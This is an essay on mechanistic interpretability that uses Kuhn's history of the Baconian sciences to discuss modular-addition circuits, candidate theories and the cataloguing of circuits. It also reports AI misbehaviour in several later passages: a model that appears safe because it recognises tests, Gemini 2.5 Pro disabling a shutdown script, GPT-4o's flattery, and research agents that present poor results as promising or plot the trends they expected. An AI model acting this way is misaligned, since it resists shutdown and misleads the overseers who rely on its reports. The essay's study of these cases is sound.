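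This is a good defence of the curve circuit, because random weights wouldn't line up along a curve and the researchers found the pattern in the trained weights themselves. It works less well for features from sparse autoencoders, because the orderly features in random networks can come from the text. Olah and Jermyn allow for this problem, giving the example of images that seem to show which parts of a picture a network relied on but mostly reproduce the picture's outlines. Under their rule, researchers must therefore exclude other sources of the structure. For the autoencoders, that required a comparison with a random network, and examining the features more closely would not have been enough.

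Researchers can find a real pattern without knowing what it is a pattern of. Hooke saw real cells in cork, but he described them as pores, and biologists did not work out that all living things are made of cells until the nineteenth century.

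## What would it take to mathematize the study of circuits?

Electricity and heat became mathematical when people found equations that described what they observed. Circuit researchers already have the equations, because a network's design and weights fix its response to every input, and they experiment to find out what those equations do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this "a peculiar reversal of the sciences". The researchers are like a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move any atom at will, but still doesn't understand the weather.

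Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the machinery that carries out the algorithm. People know essentially everything about a neural network's machinery but mostly don't know the algorithm it carries out.

Mathematizing the study of circuits would take a theory that makes refined predictions, which is the test Kuhn set in 1976. It would use the training data, the architecture and the training procedure to predict which features and circuits will form before anybody looks inside the network. Writing down a network's equations doesn't meet this test. Running the training doesn't either, because it only produces another network that somebody has to examine.

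### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have come closest to such a theory for *modular addition*, which is how people add hours. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train small networks on the same task with more numbers, often 59. The networks first memorize the sums they have seen, then much later in training quite suddenly start to get unseen sums right. People call this delayed jump *grokking*.

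Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network adds, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network places the numbers around a circle. If there are *p* numbers, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents *a* by the two coordinates of that point, cos *wa* and sin *wa*. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their coordinates by the rules that students learn in trigonometry:

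$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which works out as

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the cosine of zero is 1.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first rule gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

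With 59 numbers the neighbours are much closer together, and the answer next to the right one scores 0.99. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, which put the numbers in different orders. Suppose the frequencies are 17, 3 and 44. An answer that is 7 too high scores 0.99 on the first circle, but −0.62 on the second and 0.19 on the third. Its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

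The researchers didn't supply any trigonometry. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, without being told that 4 comes after 3.

### A second circuit for the same sum

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the network could produce a different circuit. The first algorithm, which they called the *clock*, has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, which a transformer can do with attention. When they fixed the attention so that the network always drew equally on both numbers, it still learned to add, but by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

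For 10 + 3, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). Seen from the centre of the circle, this point is at 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The network doubles the angle and gets 30° again. For some sums the average lies in exactly the opposite direction, but doubling the angle corrects for that too. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the *pizza*, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices inside the circle. Its score has an extra factor:

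$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The factor is the distance of the average from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the algorithms give different scores to the right answer:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
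| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is the centre, which has no direction, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the answers. A network with several circles usually can, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the circuits apart from the scores. When they cut a network with fixed attention down to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle the network got 33% of all sums right, and with three it got 91%. As they varied attention strength and network width, they saw sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and some did something more complicated.

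Researchers had checked the doubling step only by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) then explained that the neurons perform this step through a form of numerical integration, which estimates an area by adding up strips.

If researchers had stopped studying modular addition after finding the clock algorithm, the catalogue would have correctly described one network, but many readers would have assumed the description applied to networks in general.

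### From two circuits to a theory

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified by its remainders. For example, thirteen numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on), and seven leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

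According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle. Because the circles put the numbers in different orders, only the right answer is near the middle of the group every time. The clock and the pizza calculate positions on a circle differently, but both combine the frequencies' approximate information in this way.

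This account leads to a numerical prediction. McCracken and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen frequencies a network needs if the right answer is to beat all the others clearly. If "clearly" means by a tenth of its own score, with at least an even chance of success, their result becomes

$$m>\frac{2\ln n}{\ln(10\pi)-1}\approx0.82\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of numbers and *m* the number of frequencies. For 59 numbers this gives 4 frequencies, and for 5,900 numbers it gives 8. A network that used every available frequency would need 29 and 2,950. They trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on sums of widely different sizes, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

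But the calculation assumes that the neurons respond in waves, and it doesn't explain why training produces those waves. It also doesn't account for a large effect. A network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns all 29 frequencies for 59 numbers. If the researchers add another layer, or let the network learn its own representation of the inputs, it learns only a few. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this switch but say they don't know why it happens.

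Other theorists have studied the training itself. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that a simple two-layer network will learn the frequencies one after another, starting with those that are strongest in the encoding of the numbers. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this to sequences of operations such as rotations, and proves from statistics of the encoding which features the network learns and in what order. This kind of theory fits the definition above because it derives features from data and architecture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers a similarly wide class of tasks.

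These proofs concern idealized networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every possible sum, so it has no unseen sums to grok. In October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* still maintained that earlier work hadn't fully answered why training produces waves, partly because one earlier analysis had described the weights as waves from the start. The paper tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training examples.

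This repeats, on a small scale, the move from collected cases to a theory in several ways. Researchers described one circuit, found a second that didn't fit, then formed a concept that covered both and began to make predictions. They also had to find the right quantity to measure, as Black did with heat.

The best example of this comes from multiplication. Networks that multiply on a clock face seemed to use all the frequencies, so people thought they had a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. On a clock with 7 numbers, every number except 0 is a power of 3, after subtracting multiples of 7: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which is also 5 on this clock.) When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by exponent instead of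 by size, only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network was adding exponents.

But the researchers had an advantage that Black lacked. Mathematicians had long understood modular addition and the theory of waves on a circle, which the networks turned out to use. People who study how a network recognizes dogs or sarcasm have no such theory. A regularity from other tasks might also have misled the researchers. Networks that sort images into classes tend to place every class equally far from all the others, an arrangement known as neural collapse. With 59 classes, this takes 58 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition put their 59 answers on a flat circle instead, because 3 is closer to 4 than to 30.

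The theorists also got further with two circuits described exactly, down to the formula for the scores, than they could have with hundreds described loosely.

### Four candidate theories

Four theories might do for other circuits what this work did for addition. They have made quite different kinds of prediction:

| Theory | Best prediction so far | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | Induction heads need at least two layers of attention | Models of up to 13 billion parameters |
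| Toy models of superposition | Networks pack in extra features when each is rarely active | Directly in tiny networks, indirectly in commercial models |
| Singular learning theory | Changing the mix of training data will speed up or delay a circuit | A small language model |
| Belief-state geometry | The exact shape of a network's internal representation | A transformer trained on an artificial process with three states |

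The mathematical framework that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 describes a simplified transformer as a sum of paths through its attention heads. An induction head relies on an earlier head, which adds information to each word about the word before it. The two heads must be in different layers, so a model with one layer of attention can't contain this circuit. Elhage and colleagues had already seen induction heads in two-layer models when they gave this explanation, so it was a prediction only for the larger models that came later. Researchers can use the framework to work out which circuits an architecture allows, but not which of those circuits will form, which may be why Tan found it too low-level.

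Superposition is easiest to see in a network that represents five features in only two dimensions. It can give the features directions 72° apart. When one feature is active, it also produces a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its neighbours. The network can filter out a signal this weak, but it will mix features up when several are active at once. If each feature is active half the time, at least one of the other four accompanies an active feature in 94% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, this happens in 4% of cases, and the overlap does little harm. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements, including this one, in tiny networks.

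The toy models explain why features might overlap, but their designers chose the features and decided how often each would be active. To predict the features of a language model, somebody would first need a list of the features of human language and how often each occurs.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns how much a trained network's weights can change without making its answers worse. Suppose a network has two weights, which are off from their trained values by *u* and *v*. If the extra error is *u*² + *v*², the settings with extra error below a small limit ε form a disc of area πε, so making the limit a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. If the extra error is instead (*u* + *v*)², an opposite change in one weight cancels any change in the other. The good settings then form a long strip whose width is proportional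 to the square root of ε, so making the limit a hundred times smaller makes the strip only ten times narrower.

The power of ε, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, is called the *learning coefficient*. When two solutions have equal error, the theory predicts the one with the lower coefficient, because more settings of the weights produce it. Watanabe's results are about an idealized statistical learner, so people who apply them to neural networks have to assume that ordinary training behaves similarly.

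*Patterning* (2026) makes that assumption and uses it to control training. It measures how the parts of a small language model respond to different kinds of text, then calculates changes to the training mix that make the induction circuit form earlier or later. In a bracket-balancing task, it selects which of two algorithms the model learns by targeting that algorithm's learning coefficient. This is good evidence for the assumption, because merely finding a pattern in a finished network probably wouldn't let researchers choose which circuit forms.

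The evidence from a larger model is weaker. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified a circuit that matches closing brackets to opening ones in Pythia-1B, an open language model whose developers saved 154 snapshots of its training. They then measured how steeply the model's error rose when they disturbed each of its 144 components. If the theory is on the right track, a component should become more sensitive as its role in the circuit grows. Sensitivity and role changed together, with a correlation of 0.51, but largely because both were changing across the whole model. The measure of sensitivity was also ordinary curvature, which researchers used long before anybody applied singular learning theory to language models. One of the theory's own measures, a count of the directions in which a component's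 weights can't move freely, tracked general changes across the components, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

Other groups have applied the theory to models of up to 9 billion parameters, but Ji and colleagues say those studies had no independently identified circuit to check their results against. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), for instance, uses the theory to find clusters in Pythia models that correspond to things like HTML markup and blocks of code. This adds entries to the catalogue but doesn't yet predict what the entries will be.

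The most exact prediction comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future. In a simple example, a machine has three hidden states and prints a symbol at every step. An observer who sees only the symbols should track the probability of each state. If she starts with a third for each, and the machine prints the symbol A with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.1 in each of the others, then after seeing an A she should update the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the machine then stays where it is 70% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other states at random, her probabilities for the next step become 0.59, 0.205 and 0.205.

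An observer's beliefs about which of three hidden states a machine is in are three probabilities that add up to 1. They correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new symbol from the machine moves the point. For some machines, the points that the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with ever finer detail. Anyone who knows the machine can draw this fractal without training a network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues drew it for one three-state machine, trained a transformer to predict the machine's symbols, and found a flat slice through the network's activations that closely resembled the predicted fractal. The network had learned to represent the observer's beliefs about the hidden states, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

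This comes closer than the other three to what mathematization requires, because the theory specified the shape of a representation before anyone looked for it. However, Shai and colleagues could calculate the shape only because they knew exactly how the machine worked. Doing the same for a chatbot would require a comparable description of the process that produces human writing.

### Would a general theory describe circuits?

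In April 2026, Jamie Simon and 13 co-authors argued for a general theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call the theory *learning mechanics* and expect it to resemble physics, with solvable simple cases, useful limits, and laws about averages over many weights.

One of their examples shows how precise such laws can be. Training changes each weight by a step proportional to the slope of the error. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *s*, a weight that is off by *x* has slope *sx*. If the step size is η, the next position is

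$$x-\eta sx=(1-\eta s)x$$

When η*s* is more than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. When researchers use all the training data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there while training continues. With a step size of 0.01, it settles near 200. The law holds for networks of several designs, but it doesn't describe what they compute.

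Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. They admit that their theory alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, but they think circuit researchers could use it to work out when their assumptions are safe, for example that features are directions, or that only a few features matter for any one input. The theory might also provide a mathematical definition of "feature", which they list as an open problem. Their main evidence on internal structure is that networks with different designs and training data often learn similar representations, and that the similarity increases as the networks get larger. They add that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

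*Quick Paper Review* is favorable to the paper but calls its title too ambitious. It argues that most work in learning mechanics explains facts people already knew, and that the theory doesn't even try to describe the algorithm a particular network has learned. It also argues that toy models of superposition, which use much simpler mathematics, have been more productive than all the rest of deep learning theory, since at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them. That is a fair point about usefulness, but a tool can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong.

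He expanded on his doubts in a discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, where a commenter compared today's deep learning theory to early twentieth-century physics. He replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced its energy. He thought deep learning theorists had laws relating a network's size to its performance, similar to the statistical relations between a star's mass, brightness and temperature, but only rudimentary ideas about the mechanism.

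A few days later he partly changed his mind, writing in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that work on infinitely wide and deep networks was more interesting than he had thought. This work is directly relevant to circuits. In one kind of infinitely wide network, the internal representations hardly change during training, so the calculations are easy but the network doesn't learn features. Another kind learns features, but the calculations are harder. The commenter who made the comparison with physics reported that a theory of the second kind of network reproduces the correct algorithm for modular addition, while the theory of the first kind doesn't.

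The two sides agree that a theory will have to include the data. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues randomly relabeled a standard image dataset and trained an ordinary image network on it. The network memorized 95% of the labels. The same kind of network learns useful features from correct labels, so nobody could predict its features from the architecture and training procedure alone.

### Circuits as organisms

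Some researchers expect circuits to have regularities but few laws, as organisms do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can tend without learning how it works. *Interpretability through two lenses* contrasts this biological outlook with the search for universal principles, and quotes the physicist William Bialek, who describes biology as partly "a celebration of the complexity and diversity of life".

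Like evolution, training can preserve accidents. Evolution keeps whatever works among variations that arise by chance, and training repeatedly adjusts a network that starts from random weights. An anatomist can explain why an eye needs a lens, but she can't derive the path of every nerve from a general law. If the same is true of circuits, researchers will have to keep describing them one at a time.

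*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* discusses one important limit of the analogy. Body plans with repeated segments evolved, whereas people usually design the repeated parts of an image network. Such a network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so anyone who knows the design can be sure that a curve detector in the top left corner has an identical copy in the bottom right. The note adds that transformers leave more of this structure to be learned, so researchers can probably predict less about their circuits from the design.

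Both laws and accidents shape a network that learns modular addition. The theory predicts roughly how many frequencies the network will use, but not which ones. The usual encoding makes all frequencies equally strong, so the choice depends on the random starting weights. Zhong and colleagues found 17, 3 and 44 in one network, and different starting weights would probably have led to others. Evolutionary biology has a similar mixture. Its mathematical theory, which came decades after biologists accepted common descent, describes how quickly a useful variant spreads through a population, but no one could use it to predict that giraffes would evolve.

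A mathematical theory of circuits in language models may well predict when a circuit forms, how large it is and which of two algorithms the model ends up using, but researchers would still have to find the content of most features by observation. The results on induction circuits and bracket matching already suggest this.

How much further the mathematics can go depends on the data. Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning partly because nobody could write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats. To predict a dog-snout feature from a set of photographs, a theorist would need a mathematical description of what photographs of dogs have in common. One of the few places to look for that description now is inside the networks that have learned to recognize dogs, so theorists may need the circuit catalogue before they can replace any of it with theory.

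## What should researchers who catalogue circuits do differently?

If theorists need a catalogue of circuits before they can replace it, its compilers have to decide now what to record and how to test it. Each of Kuhn's claims implies some advice for them, though he didn't write any himself. His 1962 remark about near-random collecting is relevant to how they choose entries, and his 1976 account of the Baconian sciences is relevant to which experiments are most valuable.

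### Collect under a guess, even a doubtful one

Kuhn thought people learn more from a definite mistake than from confusion, so a circuit researcher should write down what she expects to find before she starts recording. The superposition hypothesis is a good test of this advice. It gave researchers something definite to look for, and they built sparse autoencoders to find it. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, himself included, misread the evidence.

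Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, went back to InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. This is hard to reconcile with superposition, the idea that neurons are hard to interpret because the network has too few of them, since the improved networks were no larger.

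Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it doesn't overturn the experiments on tiny networks in which features plainly overlapped. But if he is right about larger networks, the episode only half supports Kuhn's advice. Researchers could discover their mistake because the hypothesis that features overlap was definite, but it took them years, partly because they had built their main instrument on it. Relying on a doubtful hypothesis is safer when someone else is pursuing a rival. Two groups could catalogue the same model, one by neurons and one by dictionary features, and study where they disagree.

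They would need shared cases to do this. Work on modular addition went well partly because several groups studied the same small task, so they could see that the clock and the pizza were different circuits. But a shared case becomes less useful as a test once its answer is published, because a model may have memorized it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an AI agent six published circuit studies to reproduce, and its explanations looked competitive with the experts'. Then they asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about the indirect-object circuit, and it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. The agent also relied on its experimental results, since it did much worse when the researchers heavily scrambled them.

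The same study shows why researchers should recheck old labels. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The field therefore needs new test cases as well as familiar ones, preferably with answers that the testers know and those being tested don't. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small networks of this kind, trained to follow known programs.

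Cataloguers should also record observations that don't fit their categories. Cannon's Harvard star catalogue dropped Maury's mark for sharp spectral lines, and astronomers later needed it. Nobody can record everything, but circuit researchers, unlike Cannon, can save the network, inputs, code and random numbers they used, so that a later reader can repeat the run and look for whatever they ignored.

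Researchers often fail to save enough for others to reproduce their work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rerun 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten by people and twenty by other agents. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many failures were mundane, such as a missing software package, but some affected the results. In one report, the correlation used to measure how well a circuit worked was 0.66, while the rerun gave 0.72. The original had used only a subset of the examples.

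Failed experiments are also worth keeping. Khan and colleagues recommend that they stay visible to human reviewers, since somebody may have tried and failed to test an explanation that seems plausible.

### Prefer experiments that split a concept

The history of the Baconian sciences suggests that researchers who catalogue circuits should be patient, since 83 years passed between Gray's electrical experiments with thread and Poisson's theory. It also suggests that one experiment can be more useful than a long list if it shows that people have been treating two things as one. Black's mixtures of mercury and water, for example, showed that heat and temperature are different.

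Something similar happened when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model might have been better behaved, or better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. People had been reading the rate as a measure of good behaviour, but it also depended on whether the model recognised the test.

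Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, draw a similar distinction between hiding a model's knowledge and removing it. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and judge the result by whether it can still answer questions. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The model can answer wrongly in either case, but examining its neurons can help researchers tell which has happened.

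Circuit catalogues should distinguish what activates a feature from what the feature does to the output. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports a manual check of 50 automatically generated descriptions of features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The checkers found fault with 38% of them, and some described the input when the feature's role was to predict the output. A thousand more entries with only one description each would have the same problem.

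Conceptual breakthroughs are hard to plan, but researchers can search for results that don't fit their expectations. Du Fay found two electricities because a gold leaf moved in a direction he didn't expect. On this view, Sharkey's list of anomalies in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* is a better place to start than a list of successful circuits. Feature splitting, for example, might be a sign that "feature" covers more than one thing.

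Olah and Jermyn draw a related lesson from Kuhn's account of the electrical schools. Scientists in a young field have to choose what to attend to and form a concept of it before they can measure it well, as biologists had to recognise cells before they could count them.

### How networks differ from glass rods

Coulomb had to take his readings before the charge leaked away, whereas a circuit researcher can run the same input again and get the same result. The researcher can also read every weight and change any one of them. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses these advantages to argue against people who think networks are too complex to understand. He points out that biologists haven't given up on studying living things, and argues that networks should be much easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

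The eighteenth century is therefore a poor guide to how long circuit researchers will need, because electricians spent much of their time getting charge to stay where they put it. But better access doesn't remove every delay. Fahrenheit's mixing results were available for decades before Black saw what they meant, and researchers with perfect access to a network can still lack the right concept.

Electricians also had an advantage over circuit researchers, because rubbed glass behaved the same way in 1812 as in 1729, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Even a modest design change can matter, if Cammarata is right about the last layer of InceptionV1. The DeepMind team concedes that much interpretability work doesn't transfer well to new models. It recommends topics that have stayed relevant across designs, but its example, superposition, shows how hard such topics are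 to pick.

Some entries should last longer than the model they came from. Researchers have found induction heads in many transformers, and Shone and Dunlap report that *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model, reuses functions that the model's neurons already had. Cataloguers could test each important entry on the next generation of models and record whether it still holds. An entry that fails is useful too, because it might show which features of the earlier model's design or data the circuit depended on.

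### Amodei's deadline

Researchers studying electricity in 1750 had no deadline for producing a theory, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that circuit researchers do have one. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive, within five to ten years. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them in total ignorance of how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

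By Amodei's figures, the catalogue was far from complete. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a single model to contain millions. Annotating one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. If each circuit took no longer than that, one person would need 500 to 1,000 working years to get through a million.

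Amodei wanted more people working on interpretability, and export controls on chips to give them more time. His argument is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that a fuller catalogue is the quickest route to a scan of a model, since a doctor can use an MRI without knowing what every cell does.

His worry has since become more concrete. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor such a model by reading what it writes may miss more of what it is doing.

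### Does cheap collecting solve Kuhn's problem?

AI agents can already do much of the collecting. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the step in which a researcher sorts a graph's features into named groups. A language model describes each feature from examples of text that activate it, then groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored about as well as the human ones or better. The method also found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

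Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia snippets, which would cost about $50 at the lower rate. A second language model rated the graphs for interest, and the researchers judged two of the top ten interesting. In one, a highway in the text "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, so the model may have been preparing to name a river. In the other, groups of features for several Academy Award categories were active at once.

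The collector Kuhn described took the facts that were easiest to get. An agent can collect nearly all the facts, but somebody still has to recognise the ones that matter. Suppose that 10 graphs in 1,000 matter and that an automatic judge classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 9 or 10 of the important graphs and about 50 unimportant ones, so about five out of six flagged graphs will be false alarms. The judge also needs criteria, and Patel and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. People without a theory still have to guess what is relevant, but now they guess when they write the judge's criteria.

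Agents are also better at proposing explanations than at testing them. Khan and colleagues asked four models to explain the parts of their 84 networks by observing each part, forming a hypothesis and testing it with an intervention. People rated the test plans on a small sample, from 0 for no real test to 2 for a full one:

| Model | Quality of test plans | Code that ran | Parts classified correctly | Tasks identified correctly |
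|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 74% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.71 | 62% | 67% | 25% |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, so their weakness was in checking those hypotheses. When Khan and colleagues let an agent work in its own way on 31 of the tasks, it intervened in the network in only 15. In four tasks, it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the network.

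Newer models will probably write fewer broken tests, but agents can also be too optimistic about their results. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), based on the interpretability company's own experience, reports that agents tend to present poor results as promising and accept a perfect score without suspecting a bug. An agent that can't download a dataset may plot the trend it expected to find.

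Agents can also help with the checking. Bai and colleagues' agents caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found in the 30 research projects, and 51 that the experts missed. A human check took 2.2 hours on average. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, calls interpretability a "dream problem" for agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test the claims. But he thinks automation won't advance the field unless people automate some of the evaluation, and they don't yet have tools for evaluating the evaluators.

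Using agents only to produce more descriptions would therefore enlarge the heap, but using them to run experiments could shrink it. An agent could vary the conditions of a known circuit far more thoroughly than Du Fay varied those of his experiments. Researchers would do better to use agents to retest old entries and find where they fail than to add new ones. Goodfire suggests giving several agents the same question and treating agreement as replication. That works best if the agents use different models, since copies of one model may have memorized the same things and make the same mistakes.

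### Catalogue, theorise or fix something

Goodfire is still cataloguing neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published an atlas with descriptions written by agents, and argued that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata, a co-author, wants "rapid normal science" on networks, with agents running the experiments. But normal science requires an accepted paradigm, and the field has none, so his proposal is better understood as an attempt to establish one. It will succeed only if people who use dictionaries come to agree that they don't need them.

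Potts defends theory against sceptics who say AI is an engineering field that needs results more than understanding. He compares them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics, and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques in the end. Others say interpretability hasn't improved any models, but he answers that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. He also rejects the argument that simple methods with more computing power will always beat anything built on human insight. Transformers can handle very long texts partly because researchers studied how they keep track of word order and found a method that scaled better.

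Potts counts a lot of informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the field easier to defend but makes his defence less relevant to circuits. His example of induction heads is stronger because a catalogue entry led to a better design. He acknowledged in August 2025 that he still had no success story to offer on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

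The DeepMind team proposed judging the work by its practical use. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how closely they reproduced a network's activations with a given number of active features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would let them do. Kuhn had warned in 1961 about measuring before knowing which numbers matter. The team learned more by trying a specific task. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few of the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

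The team now recommends that each project have a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a real goal in AI safety. Researchers should try simple methods first. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

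The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time. It aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and advises against extending a project more than once if it still has no proxy task. Faraday's months of exploring electromagnetism would have exceeded that limit unless he had made a successful prediction. The team accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task when the research is about understanding something that matters for its goal.

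One commenter on the essay objects that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to do it, but thinks too many already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the harder problem that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, researchers will keep the techniques that win, whether or not anybody learns how the network works.

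Another commenter supports the DeepMind team by quoting Kuhn's claim that paradigms gain their status by being more successful than their rivals at solving a few problems that practitioners recognise as acute. But Kuhn also observed in *Structure* that scientists, unlike engineers, can choose problems their tools can handle rather than problems that urgently need solving. The team chooses problems partly for their urgency, so a solution may impress people who worry about AI without giving other circuit researchers a model to imitate.

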